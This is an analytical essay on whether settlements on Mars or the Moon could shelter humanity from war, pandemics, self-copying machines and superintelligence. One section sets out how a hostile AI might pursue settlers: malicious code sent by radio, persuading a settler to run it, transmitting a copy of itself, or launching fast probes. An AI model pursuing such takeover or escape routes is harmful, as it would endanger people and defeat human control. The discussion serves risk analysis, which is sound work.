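A nuclear war kills through blast, fallout and smoke that darkens the sky, none of which can cross space. Missiles could, but someone would have to build them for that purpose and aim them at people who were months away and probably no threat. Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, prefers Mars to the Moon for this reason. According to Digital Trends, he thinks a base on Mars would be more likely to survive a third world war and could then shorten the dark age that followed.

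Settlers' safety in a war depends on staying out of it, so quarantine has no role. Distance may help with this too. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that distance could remove people's reasons for fighting as well as their means. But a settlement belonging to one of the warring states, or housing its weapons, would give the other side a reason to attack.

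An engineered virus needs a carrier to cross space. A flight to Mars takes roughly six to nine months with present rockets, so most infections would cause symptoms before the ship landed, and the settlers could turn the ship away. This safeguard would fail against a virus that can go years without causing symptoms, as HIV can, or against one that somebody carried there on purpose. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that settling Mars would reduce the danger much. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he finds it hard to imagine scientists who could design a pandemic to kill every person on Earth but couldn't get the pathogen to a nearby planet.

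His objection is a good one for deliberate attacks but weaker for accidents, because a virus leaked from a laboratory isn't aimed at anybody, and a few months of travel could easily be enough to save the settlers. Deliberate attackers with an accomplice on Mars would not even need a ship, because they could send the virus's genetic sequence by radio and the accomplice could make the virus there. Quarantine would then have to cover the settlement's own laboratories, which brings back the monitoring problem that made Hawking want to leave Earth.

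Whether distance would protect against self-copying machines depends largely on the conditions they are built for. A machine that fed on plants and soil would be stuck on Earth unless it contaminated a spacecraft, and settlers could treat it much like a virus. A machine built to copy itself in space could reach the settlers on its own. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated how small such a machine might be. They took as an upper limit a detailed 1980 design that weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to copy itself. They settled on 30 grams, partly by comparison with an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine for building a factory that makes more acorns.

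Settlers could hardly quarantine themselves against 30-gram machines. They could inspect every ship that landed, but the machines could first land on an unwatched asteroid and multiply there. Armstrong and Sandberg give some reason to worry less about alien machines. Probes that hunted down young civilisations would take so few resources to send everywhere that they would have missed very few, so humanity's survival suggests that no such probes exist. This argument does not apply to machines that people might build.

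### Can a settlement keep a superintelligence out?

Musk has also described Mars as a refuge from AI. In 2012, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, visited him at SpaceX's rocket factory. In Maureen Dowd's account of their conversation for *Vanity Fair*, Musk said that people needed Mars as a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned on humanity. Hassabis replied that AI would follow them there. Musk still held that in some scenarios it wouldn't.

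*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) gives a different account, in which Musk lists world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation as his reasons for going to Mars. Hassabis tells him to add AI to the list, and Musk falls silent for almost a minute. In a *New York Times* version that Gizmodo repeats, Hassabis says the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow, and Musk is speechless. The accounts differ on which of the two men first presented AI as a threat, and it is unclear whether Musk had already considered the objection that machines could follow. Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind soon afterwards to monitor it, but he did not give up on Mars. In 2023 he told Isaacson that getting there was "now far more pressing".

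A superintelligence on Earth could reach settlers on Mars by radio, with signals taking between about 3 and 22 minutes to arrive, depending on where the planets are. The settlers would rely on computers to control their air, water and power, so malicious code could kill them. The superintelligence could also try to persuade a settler to help it, or send a copy of itself if the settlement's computers were powerful enough. Even without a transmission from Earth, a fault in AI systems there could also appear on Mars if the settlers already used the same systems. Joy's worry that problems would follow the settlers would apply to such faults too.

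*Space settlement and the time of perils* questions whether Ord should put misaligned AI in the same class as vacuum collapse, because transmitting an AI to another world requires someone or something there to accept the file and run it. Settlers could refuse software from Earth or stop listening to Earth altogether, but they would have no way to refuse a vacuum collapse. This is a fair correction to Ord, and it means that quarantine against signals is at least possible.

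But the quarantine would also deprive settlers of software updates and medical advice from Earth, and of any warning that something had gone wrong there. They would have to start it before they had evidence of danger, since an attack by radio could arrive as soon as the evidence did. Settlers would therefore face Collingridge's dilemma too. If they cut themselves off early, they would go without Earth's help year after year because of a danger that might never come.

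The astrophysicist Michael Garrett is more optimistic than Ord about what settlements could do. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that civilisations across the galaxy destroy themselves with AI before they can live on several planets. He calculates that if they typically last only 100 to 200 years after they begin to communicate by radio, only one or two would exist in the Milky Way at any time, even on optimistic assumptions about how often intelligent life arises. That would explain why astronomers have not found any. He believes a species spread over several worlds would be in much less danger. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others might survive and learn from the failure, and people could use isolated outposts to test advanced AI without risking everyone.

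Garrett's argument holds only if the AI stays where it is. He gives little reason to expect this, and in the same paper he writes that a civilisation of machines would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration". If so, a hostile superintelligence could reach the outposts more easily than the settlers had. His idea of learning from a failure elsewhere is sound if nothing that can travel survives the failure. This would be true in another case he considers, where an AI starts a nuclear war and is destroyed in it. Settlements would help much more against that than against an AI that survived.

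### How fast could a pursuer travel?

Cutting off communications would not stop a machine from physically arriving. Bostrom predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would spread rapidly through space, and Armstrong and Sandberg later estimated the resources such an expansion would need. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machines use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun, where it is made into mirrors that collect more power and beam it back. Each round takes about five years and increases the power available for the next. At this rate the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

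The mirrors would then power giant guns that shoot self-copying probes directly at other galaxies. The probes carry rockets only for slowing down. Probes with fission rockets could travel at half the speed of light and reach about 116 million galaxies. Those with antimatter rockets could travel at 99% of the speed of light and reach about four billion, though the builders would have to send 40 to each galaxy because dust would destroy most of them. The version with fusion rockets, which travels at 80% of the speed of light, needs the most energy, but launching two probes at every galaxy within its reach would take only about six hours of the Sun's output. If the self-copying part weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the same launches would take 11,400 years of that output.

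These figures show what the laws of physics seem to allow, but not that anyone can build it. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually imitate anything found in nature and automate any task. They expect this to produce AI and self-copying machines within the next few millennia, a range too wide to date the threat. They say their weakest assumptions are the amount of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of the rockets. If there were ten times as many large dust particles, it would be hard to travel beyond the nearest group of galaxies. But a pursuer would find it far easier to catch people near a neighbouring star.

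Their plan also removes much of the safety people might expect from distance. In older models of expansion, colonists hopped from one star to the next and gathered fuel at each, so remote places were safe for a long time. In this plan, the probes leave for every destination at nearly the same moment, so a more distant target only takes longer to reach.

A simple pursuit shows how little a head start is worth. Suppose a ship leaves the solar system at 0.1 of the speed of light, and a hostile superintelligence launches a pursuer 50 years later at 0.5. The ship is then 5 light years ahead. The pursuer gains 0.4 light years on it every year, so it catches the ship after 12.5 years, 6.25 light years from the Sun. If *h* is the head start in years, *v* the ship's speed and *w* the pursuer's, the chase lasts

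*hv* / (*w* − *v*) years.

A 100-year head start would lengthen the chase to only 25 years. Speed would help more, since a ship travelling at 0.4 of the speed of light with the original 50-year start would stay ahead for 200 years. If the original, slower ship stopped at the nearest star, about 4.2 light years away, the settlers would have about 16 years there before the pursuer arrived.

The pursuer would probably be faster because it could be much lighter. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes. On their figures for fusion rockets, a probe carrying a 30-gram machine would need to weigh only about 20 kilograms to stop from half the speed of light. By the same equation, even a 1,000-tonne ship would weigh about 3,300 tonnes with the fuel needed to stop from a tenth of the speed of light, and launching it would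 take roughly 5,000 times as much energy as launching the pursuer. A pursuer meant only to wreck the ship wouldn't have to slow down. One kilogram striking the ship at the speeds in the example would release as much energy as two million tonnes of TNT, although it would be difficult to hit a ship that could change course.

A group that fled Earth fast enough might still escape for good. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies are gradually moving beyond the reach of anything leaving Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group heading for the edge of the reachable universe at close to the speed of light might be impossible to catch by the time anyone worked out its direction. Many groups could also flee in every direction at once, so that some escaped. But a dominant power could prevent this by first stationing what Armstrong and Sandberg call "police probes"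 across most of the universe.

*AI Safety without Alignment*, a post on an internet forum, proposes, as a last resort, sending only information. People would transmit human biological data towards the region from which nothing can return, where no superintelligence starting from Earth could ever reach it. But nobody would be there to turn the data back into people.

### Motive and warning

An AI that could pursue people might have no reason to. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that an AI with the wrong goals would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. If that is right, Hassabis's reply to Musk is much weaker. But the argument concerns conflicts among powerful agents, each of which has something to lose by fighting. A few thousand settlers could do little to hurt a superintelligence, so it would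 have less to fear from attacking them.

Anyone who expects a superintelligence to leave Mars alone also has to explain why it killed everyone on Earth. It may have wanted Earth's materials and energy and had no interest in people, in which case it might use up what was close before going further. Or it may have killed the people who could switch it off, which settlers on Mars might be unable to do. In both cases the settlers could gain time, perhaps a lot. They would be less secure in the long run, because a superintelligence that wanted materials would eventually want those of other planets. It might also come early to stop the settlers from building a rival. Armstrong and Sandberg describe this motive in civilisations that would be content to leave the universe empty but fear that somebody else will take it.

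Distance also gives settlers warning, which helps even against a superintelligence that means to attack. If they live *d* light years away and see a pursuer leave at a fraction *w* of the speed of light, they have *d*/*w* − *d* years before it arrives. At ten light years, that is ten years if the pursuer travels at half the speed of light, but only about 37 days if it travels at 99%. They could use the time to scatter, prepare defences or shut down any AI of the same kind. A danger that destroys settlements one after another is therefore less hopeless than one that destroys them all at once, though both are included in *c* in the formula. Settlers on Mars would have months of warning against a spacecraft like today's, but none against an attack by radio, which could arrive together with the first news of it.

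## Could a settlement survive without Earth soon enough to matter?

A space settlement would protect humanity from a catastrophe on Earth only if it were self-sufficient, meaning that it could replace everything that wears out and raise new generations. People have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, but cargo ships bring nearly all their food and spare parts, and without those ships the crew would have to leave within months. If an outpost on Mars also depended on supplies from Earth, its settlers would die within a few years of a catastrophe that ended those supplies.

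A settlement can be permanent and very large and still depend on Earth. *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX* (Gioino, 2026) describes an award that Musk will receive if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and founds a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The award does not require the colony to manage without cargo from Earth.

### What settlers would have to make for themselves

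Air and water look like the easier part, at least on Mars. Since 2023 the American side of the space station has recovered about 98% of its crew's water. Settlers could replace the rest from Martian ice and make oxygen from the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. An instrument on the Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen this way between 2021 and 2023, about what one person breathes in three and a half hours. The method works, but a settlement would need far bigger machines that ran continuously.

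Food is harder, because crops have to grow in a sealed building where everything affects the air. In 1991 eight people shut themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona. Soil microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. After sixteen months oxygen had fallen from 21% of the air to about 14%, so the managers pumped more in. Volunteers at Beihang University in Beijing did better in 2017 and 2018, when rotating crews of four spent 370 days in a sealed habitat and reportedly recycled about 98% of the material they used. That is encouraging, but it was a mild test, because it lasted only a year and help was nearby. In an essay on ships that would carry generations of people to the stars, Alex Tolley treats closed life support as an obvious problem that designers may still be neglecting.

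Settlers on Mars could block most of the radiation by living under a few metres of soil. The Curiosity rover measured about 0.67 millisieverts a day on the surface, and at that rate an unshielded person would pass NASA's career limit of 600 millisieverts in about two and a half years.

Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's, or in the Moon's, which is 17%. *Mars Colonization* argues that births, rather than arrivals from Earth, would have to become the main source of new residents. After a catastrophe on Earth, births would be the only source. Soviet scientists flew male and female rats together in space in 1979, and none gave birth. Japanese researchers reported in 2023 that mouse embryos had developed normally for four days on the space station. Neither experiment tested partial gravity, and the mouse experiment covered only a small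 part of a pregnancy.

Breeding mice in an orbiting centrifuge would fairly quickly answer some of the questions about reproduction in Martian gravity, but answering them for humans will take longer. A child born on Mars in 2040 might have children in the 2060s, who would grow up in the 2080s. A settlement could therefore be self-sufficient for decades before anyone was sure of it.

Industry may be the hardest requirement, since every pump, filter and computer that keeps the settlers alive will eventually break. The most advanced machines for printing computer chips have more than 100,000 parts, made by suppliers in many countries. Settlers could bring spare chips, which are light enough that a few tonnes might last a small town for decades, or make older designs, which are easier to produce. But many medicines expire within a few years, and making them requires a chemical industry with its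 own equipment. If their industry failed, people on Mars could not go back to farming as people on Earth could, because they need machines to breathe.

### How many people would it take?

Published estimates of how many people are needed run from about a hundred to tens of thousands, largely because the studies address different questions. *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) estimates how few people could start a 6,300-year voyage to the planet Proxima Centauri b and still leave healthy descendants. In repeated simulations, a crew that began with 25 couples and a complete ban on inbreeding died out in roughly half the runs, while a crew of 98 survived every run.

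That result depends on reviewing the ship's population every year and limiting how many children people have and with whom. Real people might not obey such strict rules for 6,300 years. *HERITAGE* (2017), a paper that introduced the simulation program, reports that the anthropologist John Moore had earlier estimated that a voyage of only 200 years would need 150 to 180 people.

In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), Cameron Smith, an anthropologist at Portland State University, asked how large a crew would have to be to stay genetically diverse and survive serious accidents on a voyage of about 150 years, or five generations. *What is the Magic Number Needed by Humans to Colonize Another Planet?* reports his range as 14,000 to 44,000 people. He had recommended planning for 40,000 in a 2013 blog post, *Interstellar Migration Ship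 Population*. A lower figure of 10,000 also circulates, based on Smith's remark in Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014) that a crew of that size could survive "even a bad disease sweep" and still arrive with enough diversity.

Smith's voyage is about one-fortieth as long as Marin and Beluffi's, yet his recommended crew is about four hundred times larger, so the length of the trip hardly explains the difference. Smith wanted a margin for disasters and did not rely on centuries of managed reproduction, so his figure seems the better guide to a settlement where people choose their own partners. Frozen sperm and embryos could reduce the number of people needed, since they weigh almost nothing and would add genetic diversity to a small group.

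Neither calculation asks whether the people could do all the work. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, does, and his answer for Mars is 110. He compares the time settlers have with the time their survival requires. Some work grows with the population, but some can be shared, because one furnace or workshop serves many people. In a simplified version of the idea, let *H* be the hours each person can work in a day, *a* the hours spent on that person's own needs, and *B* the hours of shared work that the settlement needs however many people live there. Then the number of settlers *N* must satisfy

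*N* ≥ *B* / (*H* − *a*).

If shared work takes 600 hours a day and each person has six hours to spare for it, 100 people are enough. If the settlers also have to make their own chips and medicines, and the shared work rises to 6,000 hours, they need 1,000 people. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the list of things the settlers make, and 110 people are enough only if the products are simple and the tools very productive. Salotti's number also doesn't account for inbreeding, or for an epidemic that kills the only two people who can repair the furnace.

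Other estimates are rougher. *Mars Colonization* cites the astronomer Chris Impey's estimate of at least 5,000 people. The novelist Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining all present-day technology takes at least 100 million. A settlement would not need all of that technology, so the number required is probably well below Stross's figure, but a number anywhere near 110 would be surprising with today's machines.

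### Where the plans stand in late 2026

In February 2026, Musk, who had called the Moon a distraction a year earlier, announced that SpaceX would build a "self-growing city" there before building one on Mars. He thought the Moon city was possible in less than ten years, against more than twenty for Mars. According to CNN's *Musk clips his Mars settlement ambition, aims for the moon instead* (2026), he explained that ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, while the planets line up for a trip to Mars only every 26 months. Work on a Mars city would begin in five to seven years.

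By July Musk was more ambitious again. Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, reports that he hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within ten years, though he admitted the number was outrageous when only a dozen or so people had ever been to the Moon. The Chinese outlet TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图* adds that he expected the lunar city to be self-sufficient within the decade and people to reach Mars within five years.

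SpaceX was more careful with investors. Its stock-market prospectus described industry on the Moon and other planets as relying on unproven technologies that "may not achieve commercial viability", a passage quoted in Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities*. The law requires companies to list such risks, so the warning alone doesn't show what SpaceX's engineers expect. But Gioino notes that the prospectus also gave no date for a Mars colony, and that traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of SpaceX sending anyone to Mars by 2030 below 20%.

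Musk's earlier forecasts for reaching Mars have been unreliable. In 2011 he said that astronauts would get there in ten years at best and in fifteen to twenty at worst, and in 2016 he said that passengers could leave in 2024, according to AFP's *SpaceX shifts focus from Mars to Moon, Musk says* (2026). In 2020 he was confident of a landing by 2026, according to Dagens' *Musk pivots from Mars to the Moon in SpaceX's latest vision*. The predicted wait for the first crew was eight years in 2016 and five years in 2026. If it keeps shrinking by three years a decade, the crew will leave around 2043. Two predictions are too few to establish a trend, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how much to discount the current dates.

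SpaceX's Starship rocket has made progress. Around half of its launches had ended in explosions by February, according to BGR's *Elon Musk Has Shifted SpaceX's Focus From Its Mars Base* (2026). In September it reached orbit for the first time and released its satellites, although SpaceX cut the flight short for safety, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). On the next flight, its fifteenth, the upper stage spent 22 hours in space and returned to its launch tower, where two mechanical arms caught it. The booster ran out of fuel and exploded just above the sea.

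CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket* reports that Starship burns most of its propellant reaching orbit and must refuel there before going further, which SpaceX has yet to show it can do. Starship's first lunar landing, without a crew, has also been delayed. In February the target was March 2027, according to NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?*. By October it was the end of 2027, according to the Russian report *SpaceX готовит высадку на Луну уже в 2027 году* (2026).

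NASA plans to build an outpost on the Moon. Four astronauts flew around the Moon in the spring of 2026, the first people to go there in over fifty years. NASA (2026) intends to test the lunar landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land astronauts in 2028, four years after the first Trump administration's target date. The agency also wants a base near the Moon's south pole, and the Los Angeles Times' *NASA says it will build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026) reports that the first launch for the base should take place by the end of 2026.

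A first settlement could be founded sooner on the Moon than on Mars, but it would lack much of the protection that made Musk prefer Mars. The two-day flight is shorter than the incubation period of many infections, so a passenger could land before showing symptoms. The Moon is also easier to reach with a missile. Its soil is poor in carbon and nitrogen, which crops need, so a lunar city might take longer to become independent of Earth.

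### Whether to wait

The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith were enthusiastic about space settlement when they began *A City on Mars* (2023), but they concluded that people should wait. They argue that nobody knows enough about reproduction in low gravity or about sealed ecosystems to settle space responsibly, and that parents would be testing both on their children. They recommend decades of research first, and then sending many people at once, because a small settlement would be too fragile to last. They also doubt that Mars would be much use as a backup in the near future, since even a badly damaged Earth would be a better place to live.

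Advocates reply that people learn to live somewhere by going there. Robert Zubrin, who founded the Mars Society, argued in *The Case for Mars* (1996) that early crews could make fuel from the Martian air and that the radiation on such a trip was an acceptable risk. Musk adds that a war or an economic decline could end humanity's ability to reach Mars while people wait for better knowledge.

Musk's argument is a good reason to keep building rockets. It is a weaker reason to send families, because a settlement that fails for lack of a working ecosystem protects nobody. The Weinersmiths want to postpone settlement but not the research, so their position is closer to Musk's than it sounds. Sealed habitats on Earth and mouse colonies in orbit would shorten the lead time on either plan. The two sides disagree mainly about how much people can learn before they go, and they probably can't learn enough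 about the effects of partial gravity over a human lifetime.

### Three dates and the deadline

The most optimistic date for a self-sufficient settlement is 2036, for Musk's lunar city. His date for Mars is 2046 at the earliest. A cautious estimate is about 2120, assuming that people reach Mars in 2043, spend 25 years learning to run an outpost, and then need two generations to build up a population and an industry.

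The table shows the chance that the settlement is ready before the danger strikes, assuming the danger has the same chance of striking each year from 2026. The annual chances are only illustrations.

| Settlement self-sufficient in | Danger at 1% a year | Danger at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 90% | 60% |
| 2046 | 82% | 36% |
| 2120 | 39% | under 1% |

At 1% a year, even the cautious date leaves a fair chance of success, but at 5% only a settlement on roughly Musk's schedule would help much. If Vinge was right that superhuman intelligence would arrive by 2030, every date in the table is too late.

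Automation could bring the dates forward. Gioino writes that colonising Mars would require robots to build the habitats and AI that can run them without waiting for instructions from Earth. With enough of both, a few thousand people might do the work of millions. But machines that can maintain an industrial economy with little human help are close to the technology that many people want to escape. Progress that shortens *L* this way would probably shorten *T* too, so settlers worried about AI would gain less than settlers worried about an engineered virus.

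### Refuges on Earth

People could also build refuges on Earth. In *Existential Risks* (2015), the philosopher Karim Jebari proposed isolated underground refuges to protect humanity from dangers that nobody has foreseen. They would work like the barriers that engineers put around a reactor without knowing exactly which fault will occur. People would need to live in the refuges all the time, because a sudden catastrophe might leave nobody time to get inside.

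Nick Beckstead, then a researcher at Oxford, was more doubtful about the value of refuges. In *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015) he pointed out that the world already has government bunkers, submarine crews and isolated peoples. A new refuge would make a difference only if a catastrophe killed or crippled all of these groups but spared the refuge, and he thought few catastrophes would do that. His argument also applies to Mars, though less strongly, since a settlement there would escape some disasters that reached every bunker.

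Submarines are the closest thing to a working refuge today. In *Aquatic Refuges for Surviving a Global Catastrophe* (2017), Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green argue that nuclear submarines could serve as refuges after fairly small changes. They make their own power, oxygen and fresh water, and can stay away from an infected surface for as long as their food lasts. A large one carries around 150 people, more than Marin and Beluffi's minimum, although navy crews are mostly men. Turchin and Green consider such refuges second-best to preventing the catastrophe.

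*Islands as Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2019) examines whether people could survive a global disaster on islands. There are thousands of islands in very different climates, so some might escape a disaster that ruined the continents. A remote island that closed its harbour early could also keep out a pandemic, but tsunamis and diseases carried by birds could still reach it. The paper suggests combining island and submarine refuges by using an island as a submarine's base.

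A refuge on Earth can be much simpler than a settlement on Mars because its occupants only have to last until they can go outside again. A thousand people need roughly 2,200 tonnes of dry food for ten years, and stocking a bunker with it would cost a few million dollars. At the lower launch price Vinge quoted, $5,000 a kilogram, sending that food just to low orbit would cost $11 billion. If launches became a hundred times cheaper, it would still cost $110 million, and the settlers would also need air and a home.

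A settlement in space would add protection from disasters that reach every part of the Earth and last longer than any store of food, such as self-copying machines that consume plants and soil, or an asteroid large enough to sterilise the surface. A settlement on Mars would also be harder for a worldwide tyranny to find and control than a bunker. Submarines and islands offer much of the same protection from nuclear war or a pandemic, and decades sooner. Building refuges on Earth first need not delay a Mars settlement by much, because the builders of an underground refuge that could run for fifty years without supplies would have to solve many of the problems that settlers face with air, food and repairs.

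## Would settling space create new dangers, and who would be left behind?

The argument for leaving Earth assumes that founding a settlement would not create new dangers as large as the ones it guards against (A5). Daniel Deudney, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would itself threaten human survival.

### Deudney's case against settlement

Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, reports that Deudney favours more space science and more satellites to check that countries keep their environmental and arms-control agreements. Deudney opposes military expansion and what he calls habitat expansion, which covers settlements, mining and very large structures in space.

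Deudney argues that more room and more capable machines benefit people only if their institutions can restrain how that power is used. Settlers would need powerful rockets, large energy supplies and the ability to move heavy objects around the solar system, all of which can also serve as weapons. As settlements grew and broke away from the countries that founded them, more governments would control such technology, and many could steer asteroids. These governments would be rivals with no higher authority over them. Deudney doubts that people could build institutions to restrain them, since they haven't managed it on Earth, where it should be easier.

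*Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) lists six dangers that Deudney expects from settling space. Wars would become more violent, and asteroids would become more dangerous because people could aim them. Settlers might drop the restraints that people on Earth place on hazardous technology, and governments might find it easier to become totalitarian. Settlers could come to differ so much from people on Earth, in body and belief, that each side saw the other as alien. New technology would also bring dangers that nobody has thought of.

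Whoever controls a space settlement's air supply could use it to tyrannize the people who live there. In an earlier paper, *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), Gottlieb discusses a dilemma from the philosopher Tony Milligan, which is that a settlement may not be worth founding if it allows too little freedom but may not survive if it allows too much. If the only survivors of an existential catastrophe on Earth lived under permanent tyranny, that would be an existential catastrophe too.

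Deudney concludes that space settlement is not "a viable response to severe Earth problems and troubles". According to *Not so dark skies*, a pro-settlement rebuttal in The Space Review, he would have people wait at least several centuries so that they could first improve their habits.

### Turning asteroids into weapons

The astronomers Sagan and Ostro described the asteroid danger long before Deudney's book, in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994). They examined proposals to protect Earth by exploding nuclear weapons near any asteroid that was going to hit it. One large explosion might break the asteroid apart, so engineers would deflect it with several smaller ones and check its orbit after each. But the same method could steer a harmless asteroid into Earth. Sagan and Ostro thought this would be harder than deflecting one away, though not by orders of magnitude.

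An attacker would also need a suitable asteroid. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids at least a kilometre across that crossed Earth's orbit, and only about one a century would pass close enough to be diverted into Earth. The best candidate was 1991 OA, which explosions totalling about 60 megatons could send into Earth in 2070. Sagan and Ostro estimated that there were 2,000 such asteroids, so once all were found, a suitable one would pass about every five years. Astronomers now think there are closer to 1,000 and have found most of them, which by the same reasoning gives an attacker about one chance a decade. The impact of an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill more than a billion people.

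Natural impacts on that scale are very rare. Sagan put the chance of needing to deflect an asteroid in any 50-year period at about 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 500,000 a year, according to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*. The ability to deflect asteroids therefore makes people safer only if the chance of misuse is even lower. If ten governments had the ability, each one's chance of misusing it, through malice or by mistake, would have to average less than 1 in 5 million a year. Sagan and Ostro doubted that international controls could be that reliable. They recommended surveying the sky and developing deflection only once astronomers found a real threat, because the warning would probably come decades ahead.

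NASA went ahead in 2022, when its DART spacecraft struck Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, and changed its orbit around a larger one. The push was very small, and Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that a country with nuclear missiles would gain little from a weapon that takes years to arrive and that other countries could see coming. The country would also be harmed too if the asteroid was large enough to darken the sky. A settlement at war with Earth wouldn't be deterred by that harm, which is why Deudney's argument adds something to Sagan and Ostro's.

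Gottlieb replies that settlements would also improve the defence, because spacecraft launched from several parts of the solar system could reach more asteroids, and reach them sooner, than spacecraft launched only from Earth. This would help most against comets from the outer solar system, which arrive with only a few months' warning. But defence against natural impacts can remove at most that 1 in 500,000 annual risk, so even a small chance of misuse would outweigh the benefit. The reply works only if the settlements could also stop one another's attacks.

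### Would distant societies fear each other?

The philosopher Émile Torres developed a related argument, partly inspired by Deudney's work, and summarised it in the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). Settlers on different worlds would evolve differently, and would probably use technology to change their bodies and minds much faster than evolution would. Each group would also develop its own languages, religions and political systems. Some might eventually doubt whether the others were conscious, and so whether it was wrong to hurt them.

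People who can't judge each other's intentions tend to arm themselves, and each then mistakes the other's defences for preparations to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace. Within a country, people escape it by living under a government stronger than any of them, which the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres argues that no government could keep the peace between the stars, because its help would come too late. A signal takes 20 years to reach a planet 20 light years away, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light takes 80.

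Torres thinks deterrence would fail too. Victims would have to identify their attacker, which would be hard among a huge number of civilisations, and survive in good enough condition to strike back. A society that merely feared a future attack might therefore strike first. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes the academic version of the argument, in which Torres calls every second of delay in colonising space "immensely desirable".

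The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) that distance favours the defender. Invaders would have to bring everything across light years, while the defenders could draw on a whole planetary system and destroy anything worth stealing. Invaders could get the same materials more easily from billions of undefended stars. He also expects people on Earth to diverge as they modify themselves, whether or not anyone leaves. Preventing this would take repression, and in his view the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity.

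Ćirković is convincing about conquest, but the attacker Torres describes strikes out of fear, not to take anything, and destroying a settlement with a fast projectile is much easier than invading it. Ćirković's better point is that a town on Mars would not produce a new species for a very long time, so Torres's argument counts more against filling the galaxy than against building one refuge. But the two are connected, since Gottlieb counts it as a merit of Mars that settlers could make rocket fuel there for journeys further out.

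### Does leaving make the pacing problem worse?

Signal delay slows regulation because negotiators must wait for each message to arrive and for the reply to travel back. Twenty exchanges between Earth and Mars would add at most about 15 hours. Five exchanges with a settlement near Proxima Centauri, 4.2 light years away, would add 42 years, and the technology being regulated would have changed long before the negotiators agreed on a rule.

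Gottlieb takes a rough limit from Kohler (2019), who looked at the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and suggests that a government can hold together if messages arrive within about three months and an army within about six. Gottlieb concludes that Earth could govern Mars but not Proxima Centauri. Mars may be closer to the limit than he allows, because enforcement depends on people as well as messages. Ships can leave only every 26 months, so an inspector who had just missed a departure would arrive almost three years later. Even at METR's older rate, the task horizon of AI agents would double nearly five times in that period.

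Inspectors could live on Mars permanently, but they would need the settlers' cooperation. As long as a settlement depends on Earth for spare parts, Earth can threaten to withhold them. A self-sufficient settlement can ignore that threat, so the independence that makes it a refuge also removes Earth's easiest way to enforce rules there.

More settlements also mean more places where someone could release a danger that reaches everyone. Suppose that in the insurance formula each settlement, including Earth, has a 2% chance of releasing such a common-cause danger, as well as the same 10% chance of failing separately. The chance of losing everyone is then 11.8% with Earth alone, 4.9% with two settlements, 6.0% with three and 13.2% with seven. These numbers are only illustrative, and a town of a few thousand people would probably be much less able than Earth to create such a danger. But they show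 how a first refuge could make humanity safer while continuing to add settlements could increase the risk again.

Gottlieb doubts that settlers would relax the rules on superintelligence, one of Deudney's examples, because they would know that distance didn't protect them from it. This assumes that people avoid building things they know to be dangerous, but plenty of developers on Earth already build AI systems that they describe as dangerous. Gottlieb seems right to expect that superintelligence, if it comes at all, will arrive before settlements or alongside them. He also suggests that remote laboratories could make some research safer, which is plausible for a virus that has no way of travelling. Leaving Earth therefore seems to worsen the pacing problem mainly for dangers that can cross space, which are also the ones a refuge helps least against.

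### Settling under agreed rules

Crawford, a planetary scientist who supports settlement, agrees with Deudney that lawless expansion into space would be dangerous. He proposes building the institutions needed to govern it, starting with a stronger United Nations or a World Space Agency. In the long run he wants a federal world government that handles only the problems countries can't solve alone, and then a similar federation of planets. He argues that people need much of this anyway to deal with nuclear weapons and climate change. He also hopes that seeing Earth from space will give people the sense of common identity that a world government would need.

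Deudney agrees with part of this. In a 2018 essay that Crawford quotes, he wrote that dealing with nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics almost certainly requires some form of world government. But if Crawford's federation came first, settlement would be safer and less urgent, because the federation could regulate the dangerous technology. Crawford's plan is therefore of little use to people who want to leave because they think governments can't cooperate.

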